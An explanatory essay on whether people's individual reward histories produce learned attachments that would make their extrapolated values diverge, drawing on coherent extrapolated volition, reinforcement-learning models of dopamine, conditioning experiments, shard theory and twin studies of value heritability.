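# Individual learning histories as a source of divergence in extrapolated values

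## The question and the ideas it rests on

Two people with the same genes and the same upbringing can still come to want different things, because different things have happened to them. Suppose Anna and Clara are identical twins who grew up in one house. Anna had her first kiss on the bank of a river outside town, and Clara had hers in a car park. Thirty years later, Anna loves the river for its own sake. She would be sad if someone dammed it, even if she were never going back, while Clara would hardly notice.

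Most people have attachments like Anna's, to a place or a trade or a football club, and in everyday life these cause little trouble. They matter more for theories in which what is good for people, or what a powerful AI ought to do on their behalf, depends on what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If Anna would still love the river under those conditions, then she and Clara would still want different things, and so, presumably, would several billion other people with attachments of their own. The question is whether desires of this kind would make people's considered wishes diverge, and whether the desires people inherited from evolution would keep those wishes similar.

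### How a means becomes an end

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which uses "terminal" for intrinsic, gives the example that people do not usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. They no longer want to drive because driving can't get them chocolate. This suggests a rough test of whether a desire is intrinsic, which is whether it remains when its object no longer leads to anything else, as Anna's does. Some desires are both intrinsic and instrumental. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people acquire their ends, mentions a runner who runs for health and also enjoys running.

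Means have turned into ends over the history of the species. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat, sought status and loved their children left more descendants, so these likings spread. Yet as Read the Sequences' *Thou Art Godshatter* points out, nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry). Nobody before then could have wanted sweetness as a means to it. Brains treated sweetness as rewarding, and people later invented cookies and condoms. An evolved leftover is an intrinsic desire that evolved because it served reproduction, but that people hold without caring about reproduction. A short entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes the change as values that were instrumental to fitness becoming terminal for humans. "Instrumental" here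 means only that the desires promoted fitness, since no ancestor held them as part of a plan to reproduce.

The change is easier to observe within one life. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used money as the clearest example. He argued that money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people first want it for what it buys. Many then come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. A joiner who took up the trade for the wages and still planes boards in retirement has gone through something similar. Laboratory rats have too. In one experiment that Rigoli reviews, rats worked to see a visual cue that had once signaled sugar water, even after the experimenters had made the sugar water repellent to them. A learned leftover is an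 intrinsic desire that a person acquired because its object once brought that person reward. Anna's river counts if we allow that the reward came with the river rather than from it.

Mill would have objected to using these examples to show that people have different ultimate ends. He held that people who love money for itself desire it as a part of their happiness, so happiness is everyone's only ultimate end. But if happiness includes money for one person and a river for another, they still want to protect different things.

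Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, models how people born with the same basic values could come to hold very different ultimate values. The model's bottom level consists of basic values such as food, pain and social esteem, which are inborn and nearly universal. Its top level consists of ultimate values, the general aims that organise a life, which vary enormously. Alexander the Great's was conquest, Anthony of Egypt's was solitude with God, and Socrates' was the pursuit of truth. In the worked example, Alexander compares conquest, philosophy and luxury by how reliably each would bring basic rewards across the battlefield, the palace and the public square. Conquest wins, largely because it brings admiration. He then pursues it as an end, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. The probabilities are invented for illustration, so the example is not evidence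 about the real Alexander, but it shows that shared inborn rewards do not by themselves guarantee shared ends.

### Extrapolated volition

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want with fuller knowledge, better reasoning and more reflection. The standard example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him, because he wanted the box only for the diamond. In the sense that matters for helping him, Fred wants box B.

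Related ideas appeared earlier in moral philosophy. The article on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, an online forum, lists several, including the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and the "ideal advisor" theories of Harsanyi and Railton, which are based on what a better-informed version of a person would recommend.

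Fred's case is easy because what he learns changes only an instrumental desire, and he still wants the diamond as much as before. Anna is not mistaken about which river she kissed someone beside, and there is no fact like the one about box A that would correct her.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act where humanity's extrapolated volitions agree. Four clauses describe how the extrapolated people differ from their present selves. The first is that they *knew more*, as with Fred and the boxes. The second is that they *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see and prefer a much simpler way.

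The third clause, that they *were more the people we wished we were*, is more powerful because it can remove a desire altogether. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If an extrapolation reduces it, as Fred would wish, the extrapolated Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

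The fourth clause is that people *had grown up farther together*. Real people change one another's minds and sometimes make one another kinder, so Yudkowsky did not want to know what each person would decide alone. This clause could either reduce or increase the differences left by individual learning. Imagined years of life together would give people shared experiences, but would also give each person new things to grow fond of.

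Yudkowsky's scheme also limits a person's volition to the desires that the person would want it to take into account. The procedure would therefore have to determine whether Anna wants her love of the river to count. Fred regards his hatred as a fault to be removed, but people usually don't regard their love of something that way, so Anna may well want hers to count.

Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean the degree to which an extrapolation's result is unpredictable or could come out in several ways. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, that person's volition about bananas has spread. Disagreement between people is different, since Anna's extrapolation might settle firmly on saving the river and Clara's on not caring, with no spread in either. Learned leftovers could plausibly produce both spread and disagreement. Yudkowsky describes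 the ideal version of the procedure as, among other things, seeing what a person would think after growing up for fifty more years, which is ample time for accidents like a first kiss.

CEV acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, with some allowance for how much they care, and leaves options open where they do not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives two examples. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI should not choose one for them.

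Yudkowsky touched on individual history once in the 2004 paper, when answering a question about how finely the procedure would need to model each mind. He guessed that most individual details might just add to spread, or might not fit well enough with the rest of humanity to affect the result. If so, the collective answer would leave out Anna's river and much of what particular people love most.

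### The argument

In this report, a person's "reward history" means the sequence of rewards and punishments that person has experienced.

1. Nearly everyone has much the same evolved leftovers.
2. A person's learned leftovers depend on that person's reward history, and reward histories differ.
3. Reflection keeps both. People who knew more and reasoned better would go on wanting what they already want for its own sake, wherever the desire came from.
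4. So if an extrapolation keeps learned leftovers, it gives different results for different people.
5. So a method that acts only where extrapolated volitions agree has less to act on than it would have if people had evolved leftovers alone.

The first premise would be false if inborn desires varied a great deal. Rigoli grants that people differ in how much they value even universal rewards such as sweetness, and that experience can change this value further, as repeated use of an addictive drug does. Less obviously, the premise would also be false if people described their desires in the same words but wanted different things. For example, parents everywhere want their own children to thrive, but "my child" refers to a different child for each parent. This desire is agent-relative, meaning that its content refers to the person who has it.

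Premise 2 would be false if people with different histories tended to learn the same things. Nearly everyone who grows up with money learns that it is useful, and many may come to love it. People may also learn from one another what to value for its own sake. In a study of three-to-five-year-olds that Rigoli discusses, rewarding children with plastic discs improved their work only after they had watched other children receive the discs. If people learn to love things in this way, a whole town might love the river, and these learned values would differ more between cultures than between individuals within a culture. A strong genetic influence on what people learn to love would also weaken the premise.

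The third premise seems the most open to doubt, although the half about evolved leftovers looks safe. The essay *humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a hypothetical offer in which a person dies now and something made from their atoms spends its existence spreading their genes. Hardly anyone would accept, and hardly anyone who learns why sugar tastes good stops liking it. So knowing the origin of an evolved leftover does not remove it. One might expect the same of learned leftovers, since Anna knows why she loves the river.

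*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* offers a rival account of what Anna has learned, which treats reward as evidence about one's values. Someone who tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, and enjoys them concludes that escamoles are good. Like any conclusion from experience, this can be wrong. Anna's attachment might likewise be closer to a learned estimate of how rewarding something will be, which better information can correct. Perhaps she attributed to the river a reward that came from the kiss. If most apparent learned leftovers are like that, reflection would remove many of them and the argument would be much weaker. If reflection also removed evolved leftovers, say because people came to wish they cared less about status, the supposed common ground would shrink too.

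Step 4 does not follow from the earlier premises alone. People who start from different places might still converge, meaning that their extrapolated volitions come to have the same content, if arguments or a longer common life led them there. Step 5 can fail even if people never converge in what they love. Anna and Clara might both want, on reflection, a world in which each person gets to keep the things she loves. A method for finding agreement would then find it in this more general rule, which both accept.

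### Different desires and conflicting desires

That possibility depends on the difference between differing desires and conflicting ones, since "disagree" can mean either. Two people's desires differ when their contents differ, and conflict when satisfying one person leaves the other unsatisfied. Different tastes in pizza toppings don't conflict as long as everyone can order separately. Anna's love of the river and Clara's indifference to it don't conflict either, and still wouldn't if Clara loved a cinema in the town. Their desires would conflict if Clara wanted the valley flooded for a reservoir.

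People can come into conflict because they want the same thing, as two candidates for mayor do. Yudkowsky's example is Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. A second Dennis with the same ambition would make the conflict worse. Yudkowsky responds to such claims by deleting the claimant's name from any advice on what the AI should do. Dennis then has to recommend a general policy, and even a selfish person could not expect to gain from a policy of handing the world to whoever demands it.

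Whether two people's desires conflict depends partly on circumstances. Arbital describes two people who ask for juice when the helper can bring only one kind. It suggests that the helper look for a juice both would like. Failing that, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and use something like a coin toss to decide who gets their preference. If the helper could bring two kinds, there would be no difficulty, however different their tastes.

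This complicates the contrast between evolved and learned leftovers. The wish for status is a good candidate for an evolved leftover that nearly everyone shares, but it sets people against one another because not everyone can rank above everyone else. A widely shared desire can therefore give a method like CEV little agreement to act on. Anna's love of the river is hers alone, but it usually takes nothing from anyone else, and others may be content to let a person have a purely private desire of this kind.

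## How one person's history of rewards produces desires that another person lacks

Anna's love of the river began with an event her brain processed as rewarding. Psychologists and neuroscientists can describe fairly precisely how such an event changes what a person expects to enjoy. They know less about how it could make someone want the river for its own sake, and the argument about diverging values depends on that step.

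### From a reward to a stored value

The innate reward function is the inborn brain machinery that decides which events count as rewarding or punishing. A sweet taste counts as rewarding for nearly everyone. When such an event happens, the brain compares the reward with what it had predicted. The difference is the reward prediction error, and learning moves the prediction part of the way towards what actually happened:

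V ← V + α(r − V)

The learner updates its expectations with the rule V ← V + α(r − V), where the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. V is the reward the learner expects from an option, place or object, and r is the reward it has just received. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves V. If V is 0.5, r is 1 and α is 0.5, the new V is 0.75. A second reward of 1 raises V only to 0.875, because the learner now expects more, and a fully expected reward leaves V unchanged.

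Rearranging the rule gives V ← (1 − α)V + αr, which is a weighted average of the old value and the latest reward. Each new experience multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − α. With α at 0.5, the learner's starting value has about 3% of the total weight after five experiences.

Value also passes to things that come before a reward. An extended version of the rule accounts for this by using the stored value of whatever comes next in place of r. Suppose a child hears a jingle, then sees an ice-cream van, then gets an ice cream worth 1. The jingle and the van both start at 0, and α is 0.5. After the first afternoon, the van has a value of 0.5, but the jingle is still at 0 because the van had no value when it followed the jingle. On the second afternoon, the jingle moves halfway towards the van's 0.5 and reaches 0.25, while the van rises to 0.75. After the third, they are at 0.5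 and 0.875. Money can pick up value in the same way, since it regularly comes before things people enjoy.

Recordings from monkeys fit this account well. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) reviews experiments on the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These cells fire strongly when a monkey gets unexpected juice. Once a signal reliably comes before the juice, they fire at the signal and much less at the juice. If experimenters add an earlier signal, the response moves to that one. When the monkey gets less juice than it expected, firing drops. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate a macaque's dopamine cells after it saw certain objects. The macaque came to choose those objects over others that brought the same juice without the light, which suggests that dopamine activity helps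 create value as well as reflect it.

The equation is still a simplification, because dopamine also signals surprises that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Their dopamine response to the later cue faded as they got used to it and returned when the experimenters swapped the cues, although no reward was involved. This matters little here, because the argument depends only on unexpected rewards raising the value of what came before them.

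### Creating likings in the laboratory

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing because it has appeared with something they already like or dislike. Advertisers rely on it when they show a perfume next to a famous actress. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52, 95% CI 0.47 to 0.58). The effect was stronger in people who had noticed which things appeared together.

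*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) reports seven preregistered experiments in which 1,071 participants learned through their own actions, which is closer to how most people encounter rewards. Each participant saw pictures of food and Chinese characters, and learned which key to press for each. The right key for an appetising picture made an invented brand name appear, such as Morag, and the right key for an unpleasant picture made another appear, such as Struan. In the first four experiments, participants who went straight on to the ratings preferred the brand that had followed appetising food, by 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. They also tended to prefer the Chinese character that had led to the same brand, although that character had never led to food. This effect was smaller and less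 consistent, but it resembles the way value passed from the van to the jingle.

With other participants, the experimenters tried to undo the liking before collecting ratings. In one version, they showed each brand name on its own twenty times. The update rule implies that the liking should have shrunk with each showing, since nothing good followed, but Hughes and colleagues detected no difference from the people who had skipped this stage. Reversing the pairings worked much better. When Morag began to follow unpleasant food, the preference for it fell by about one standard deviation, although people's choice between two bottles of milk carrying the brand names did not detectably change. Across the wider literature, Hofmann and colleagues did find weaker effects after people had seen the object alone, so likings of this kind can weaken somewhat when the reward stops.

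The effects are also smaller when researchers try to change attitudes and behaviour outside this kind of task. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 23,845 people, found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. Effects were smaller when researchers measured them later, and there were some signs that weak results had gone unpublished. A half-hour session with invented brands also differs greatly from thirty years of caring about a river. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists the relevance of such findings to everyday life as one of the most important open questions. The experiments make it believable that a chance pairing could create a liking, but they give little idea of how many of a person's strongest desires began that way.

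### Why identical learners part ways

Suppose that Anna and Clara, aged ten, can spend each Saturday either fishing or sketching. A day of either activity is worth 0.5 on average to each girl. Both girls start with a stored value of 0.5 for each activity, and the learning rate α is 0.5. On the first Saturday their father takes them both fishing. Anna catches a trout, which is worth 1, and Clara catches nothing, which is worth 0. Anna's stored value for fishing rises to 0.75 and Clara's falls to 0.25. From then on each girl picks the activity with the higher stored value, so Anna fishes and Clara sketches.

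To isolate the effect of that one day, let every later Saturday be worth exactly 0.5, whatever the girls do.

| Saturdays so far | Anna's value for fishing | Clara's value for fishing, if she chooses freely | Clara's value for fishing, if her father takes her every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
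| 4 | 0.531 | 0.25 | 0.469 |

Anna's value for fishing falls towards the correct figure but never below the 0.5 she has stored for sketching, so she keeps fishing. Clara's value for fishing stays at 0.25 permanently, because she could correct it only by fishing, and the low value is why she doesn't fish. Because of one trout, Anna might be a keen angler twenty years later and Clara might draw for a living.

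The gap shrinks if something makes Clara fish anyway. Each time two people have the same experience, good or bad, the difference between their stored values is multiplied by 1 − α. After the first Saturday, the twins' values for fishing are 0.5 apart. Five more Saturdays of fishing together, with the same results, would leave them less than 0.02 apart.

Clara might also return to fishing of her own accord after a bad run of sketching. Two worthless days in a row would lower her value for sketching from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125, which is below her value for fishing. She would then try fishing again, and one excellent day would raise its value to 0.625. If every day is worth either 0 or 1, a bad enough run will eventually come, so Clara's avoidance of fishing is temporary. But the avoidance can last indefinitely when the option she has settled on is dependable, as a decent job or a familiar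 neighbourhood often is.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Slower learning weakens the bias. If α were 0.1, Clara's miserable day would have lowered her value for fishing only to 0.45, and three slightly disappointing days of sketching, worth 0.3 each, would send her back to fishing. With α at 0.5, days like those would never lower her value for sketching to 0.25. But slow learners also stay longer with options that really are poor, as Denrell and March point out.

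Trying a disappointing option less often, without avoiding it completely, can be enough to bias a learner against it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers people who try something twice, then try it ten more times if the average was good but only once more if it was bad. The true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Their final estimates average −0.141, and about 59% of them underestimate the payoff, because later experience dilutes a good start more than a bad one. Someone whose first two tries averaged 1 can expect an overall average of about 0.17 after ten more, while someone whose first two averaged −1 can expect an overall average of about −0.67 after one more.

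Better reasoning helps only partly. Denrell also considers ideal Bayesian learners, who give each piece of evidence the weight it deserves. Their estimates have no bias on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow a bell curve, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the average for options of that kind. The problem comes from which experiences people collect, and more experience removes it. In CEV's terms, knowing more should do more than thinking faster to remove differences like the one in how much the twins value fishing.

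Animals trained on the same task can learn different ways of doing it. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or the right of a screen. Each correct turn earned a drop of water. Thirty mice learned the task. Some responded to patterns on both sides, while others responded to patterns on only one side and turned the other way whenever nothing appeared there. Both methods worked about equally well. A mouse's preference for one side in the first days predicted which method it would use weeks later. That preference probably came partly from chance runs of reward and partly from an inborn bias such as pawedness.

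Some such differences have sources other than history. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, a study of mice on a similar task, responses present before learning accounted for the paths that individuals took. The mice also all wanted the water or sugar water but differed in how they got it, so the experiments are better evidence about learned means than about learned ends.

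The order in which people learn things can also give them different desires, even if they are equally lucky. Once one cue fully predicts a reward, a second cue that appears alongside it gains no value, because the reward no longer produces a prediction error. Psychologists call this blocking, and Alikaya and colleagues report that dopamine cells don't develop a response to the blocked cue. For example, a boy might learn that his grandmother's visits bring praise. If she later starts playing chess with him and praises him as much as ever, chess gains no value because he already expected the praise. Another boy might first earn praise at a chess club and only later play with his grandmother. He already expects praise when he plays chess, so her visits gain no value. The boys could then spend identical evenings for years, with one looking forward to seeing his grandmother and the other to playing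 chess.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on how reward shapes desires. The first desire to predict a reward accurately persists, because accurate prediction stops the process that would have changed it. Repeating the same evenings would not make the two boys' desires converge, since neither boy is ever surprised. They would have to experience the chess and the grandmother separately. So people can keep wanting different things after any amount of shared experience if that experience never separates the things they credit for the reward.

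### Learned estimates and learned leftovers

Clara's value of 0.25 for fishing is a learned estimate. It is too low, because fishing is worth 0.5 to her, and a few more trips would correct it. If experience left people with only estimates, better information could in principle remove all the differences that luck had produced. People might still enjoy different things, but only because their reward functions or circumstances differed.

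A desire left over from past learning has no amount of future reward to match. Suppose Anna finds out that she will never see the river again, and that what happens to it won't affect how much she enjoys the rest of her life. She should then expect no enjoyment from it. If she still wants the river left undammed, her desire isn't a prediction of reward that better information could correct. She may still have false beliefs about the river, for example that it is clean, and learning the truth might change how she feels.

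A person can want something both for the enjoyment they expect from it and for its own sake. Anna might visit the river on a wet afternoon and enjoy it less than she expected, but still want the river to be there. Byrnes writes in his essay that he prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and would not mind if his brain someday changed that preference, but he would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who wants chocolate mostly for the enjoyment loses nothing by switching to an equally enjoyable flavour, whereas a parent loves particular children, and another source of equal enjoyment would not replace them.

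The invented brands show how hard it is in practice to tell estimates from leftovers. A liking for Morag that survives twenty showings with no food looks like a leftover, but it could also be an estimate that nothing has yet contradicted. Hughes and colleagues had told participants that these were real products on sale in Europe, so someone who had seen Morag with appetising food might reasonably have concluded that it was a good brand. Seeing the name by itself would be no evidence against that. Only the reversed pairings gave people contrary evidence, and those lowered their ratings.

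### How wanting could outlast the reward

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill explained the love of money by money's constant association with other pleasures. Value passes from the van to the jingle in a similar way. But if the van stops coming, the update rule removes the jingle's value. Association therefore explains how money could gain value, but a desire that stays strong after the rewards have stopped needs a further explanation.

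In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer has that motive, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money. A third is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only out of duty or fear of the neighbours, but comes to love the child through caring for it.

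Allport thought that this made people's motives "almost infinitely varied", and he rejected his contemporaries' attempts to trace every adult interest to a short list of shared instincts. He wrote that many people entirely lack some of the supposedly universal needs. If he was right, learning can replace parts of a common core of evolved desires as well as add personal attachments to it. His evidence for this strong claim was mostly everyday examples, along with some animal experiments. In one, rats that had learned a habit while hungry kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. A rat can do something out of habit without wanting anything from it, so that experiment doesn't show that the rats had acquired a new desire.

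William McDougall, a psychologist who held that all motives draw on instincts, had already objected to this kind of view. If practised means turn into ends, he argued, people who have walked and dressed themselves for decades should have a powerful urge to do so, and they don't. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim. People want to practise a skill for its own sake only while they are still perfecting it, as a toddler babbles for the sake of babbling. They soon perfect walking, which then becomes a mere means, but they never finish perfecting art, science or love, so their interest in these can last a lifetime. This account fits the workman and the scientist well, but it fits the sailor less well, because he isn't trying to perfect anything when he misses the sea.

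The update rule suggests a different explanation for the sailor. He works in a bank, so he no longer has the experiences that could lower the value he has stored for the sea. Anna's value for the river would last in the same way if she had moved to another city. The workman, though, does his work every day and would notice if doing it carefully had stopped being rewarding. Perhaps it never did, because he still gets an inborn satisfaction from mastering something. On this reading, neither man is a clear case of a learned desire that has outlasted its rewards. The mother is harder to explain this way, since she stands by her son even though, in Allport's telling, he has become a disgrace and a burden to her. But evolution may have prepared parents to form this sort of bond.

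Byrnes's account of desire explains how a leftover could arise without any special process. On this account, a person plans using desires, and a separate process edits those desires whenever reward differs from what the person expected. This process crudely raises or lowers the appeal of whatever the person is thinking about at the time. Someone who gets an unexpected reward while thinking about a friend comes to want the friend's company, and can then make plans about the friend without thinking about reward. The value may have begun as a prediction of reward, but it works in planning as a desire for the thing itself. Byrnes therefore expects people to have at most a weak desire for reward as such, alongside many desires for things in the world.

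Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that a similar process produces human values in general. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that reinforcement has built up and certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke or spend time with the friend. After enough of these episodes, the person has a friendship shard, which affects choices when the friend is around or comes to mind. A person who had met different friends, or told jokes to a less receptive audience, would have different shards.

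Pope and Turner also argue that most human values could hardly have arisen except through learning from rewards. For genes to wire in a fear of death directly, for example, they would have to connect some fear circuit to the brain cells that represent death. But a child has to learn what death is, and the cells that come to hold the concept are unlikely to be the same in any two people, so genes cannot specify the connection in advance. Pope and Turner conclude that genes supply fairly crude reward circuits that respond to things they can detect, and learning builds the rest. Byrnes agrees that genes cannot locate learned concepts in the brain, but adds that they might still produce a specific fear indirectly, by shaping what people learn. The argument therefore rules out direct wiring but leaves open how similar different people's desires will be.

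Another criticism of shard theory comes from the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thinks it leaves too little room for genes. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, grants that it fits what psychologists know about conditioning but objects that it neglects top-down influences on what people come to value. The conditioning experiments give this objection some support, since Hofmann and colleagues found that likings changed more when people knew which things went together. If what people notice and believe affects what they learn from a reward, then Anna and Clara could come away from the same event with different desires. Equally, people whose culture teaches them to understand an event in the same way could develop more similar desires.

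### A short list of rewards and a long list of likings

Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward function would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. For comparison, he puts the number of human genes at about 25,000 and the number of brain connections at around 100 trillion. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour and, he supposes, some 5,000 other things, but no one has 5,000 genes for these particular likings. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty to his liking for the river. Experience contributes as well, and he says he would probably like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.

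These are rough guesses, but the gap between them is so large that even if they were off by a factor of a hundred, most of the detail in what a person wants must come from somewhere other than a direct list in the genes. People don't necessarily differ in most of that detail, since people with different histories can still learn the same things. The comparison shows how much people could differ, but the actual difference has to be measured.

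Byrnes also objects to the word "values" in shard theory, because he thinks Pope and Turner use it for what he would call desires. He uses "desire" very broadly, to cover wanting to get out of debt, being unable to resist another cigarette and liking a song, whether or not the person approves of the desire. Few people would call a craving one of a smoker's values if the smoker wished it would go away. Many learned desires are also slight, such as a preference for one brand of chocolate that a person would give up without regret. Two people could therefore differ in thousands of learned desires but differ much less in what they care about most.

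## How much of the difference between people's values comes from individual experience

Researchers study twins to find out how much individual experience contributes to differences in people's values. If identical twins raised together differ in how much they care about tradition, their shared genes and home can't explain the difference, so something must have affected them differently.

### How a twin study divides up the variation

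Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. Researchers give many pairs the same questionnaire and calculate the correlation between one twin's score and the other's. The correlation is 1 if twins' scores always match, and 0 if twins are no more alike than strangers.

The standard model splits the variation in a population into three shares that add up to 1. A is heritability, the share that goes with genetic differences. C is the share that goes with whatever else makes children from one home alike. E is the nonshared environment, which is everything left over, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have their genes and their home in common, so their correlation is A + C. Fraternal twins have the home in common but only half the genes, so theirs is ½A + C. Rearranging gives:

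- A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)
- C = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation
- E = 1 − identical correlation

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. For social values, the average correlation was 0.49 for identical twins and 0.41 for fraternal twins. On these figures, genes (A) account for 2 × (0.49 − 0.41) = 0.16 of the variation, the home (C) for 2 × 0.41 − 0.49 = 0.33, and the nonshared environment (E) for 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

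The figures for genes and the home are uncertain because both depend heavily on the correlation between fraternal twins, which had a standard error of 0.06. If its true value were 0.35, genes would account for 28% and the home for 21%. Polderman and colleagues got 27% for the home when they averaged the estimates reported by individual studies, and Bioscience Technology's *In-Depth Look at History’s Largest Genetic Twin Study* (2015) gives the heritability of social values as 30%. The nonshared figure is more certain, since it depends only on the correlation between identical twins. It is also higher than the 36% found across all traits, where correlations of 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins give 60% for genes and 4% for the home.

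Some of what the model attributes to the home may be genetic, because people tend to choose partners with similar politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. Fraternal twins born to such couples share more than half of the genes that matter for politics, and the simple model counts their extra similarity as an effect of the home.

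These shares describe differences across a population, not the makeup of a single person. A heritability of 30% doesn't mean that genes supplied 30% of Anna's values, nor does it measure how much a trait depends on genes in general. Byrnes points out in *Heritability*, an essay on how to interpret such figures, that the number of arms people have could have a low heritability. Genes build arms, but most of the variation in their number probably comes from accidents.

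### Estimates for values and attitudes

Much of the research on values uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges values along two dimensions. One sets self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of others, against self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and power. The other sets openness to change against conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition.

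*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and sorted the results by this scheme. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range probably overstates how heritable values are, because it leaves out estimates too small to reach significance. The effects of the home were generally weaker than those of genes, and the nonshared environment contributed to every value.

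In *Values in middle childhood*, 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins completed a picture-based survey. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath gave a questionnaire to 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes research on how far Australian twins accepted two utilitarian ideas: that people should care about everyone's well-being impartially, and that harming some people can be right if it does enough good.

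Waller and colleagues (1990) studied the religious values of twins raised together and twins raised apart. Cesarini and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, studied risk-taking by having Swedish twins make choices about money.

| Study | What it measured | Share that goes with genes |
|---|---|---|
| *Values in middle childhood* | Self-transcendence | 29% |
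| | Self-enhancement | 47% |
| | Conservation | 31% |
| Knafo and Spinath | Two groups of values | 34% and 49% |
| PsyPost | Impartial concern for everyone | 58% |
| | Accepting harm for a greater good | 42% |
| Waller and colleagues | Religious values | 52% |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Risk-taking and giving | About 20% |

In the Israeli, German and Australian studies, the home contributed little, which leaves about 40% to 70% of the variation for the nonshared environment. Religion is partly an exception. Polderman and colleagues found a pattern of correlations for religion and spirituality that suggests the home has a substantial effect, and the home seems to matter more for teenagers' religiousness than for adults'.

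All these studies measure broad priorities. Two people who both care a great deal about nature get the same score, even if each wants to protect a different valley. Anna and Clara could match on every question and still disagree about whether the river is worth saving. Twin studies therefore provide almost no evidence about how much an attachment as particular as Anna's comes from individual experience.

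### What the nonshared share contains besides learning

Some of the nonshared share has nothing to do with learning, so it doesn't measure the effect of individual experience alone. If Clara misreads a question or answers it in a bad mood, her score moves away from Anna's, and the model counts the difference as nonshared environment.

Kandler and colleagues estimated how much such errors matter, using answers from 5,089 members of 1,440 German families. They measured right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for collective security and established conventions, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Earlier studies had attributed about 60% of the variation in social dominance orientation to the nonshared environment. After correcting for measurement error, Kandler and colleagues estimated 37% for social dominance orientation and 14% for authoritarianism.

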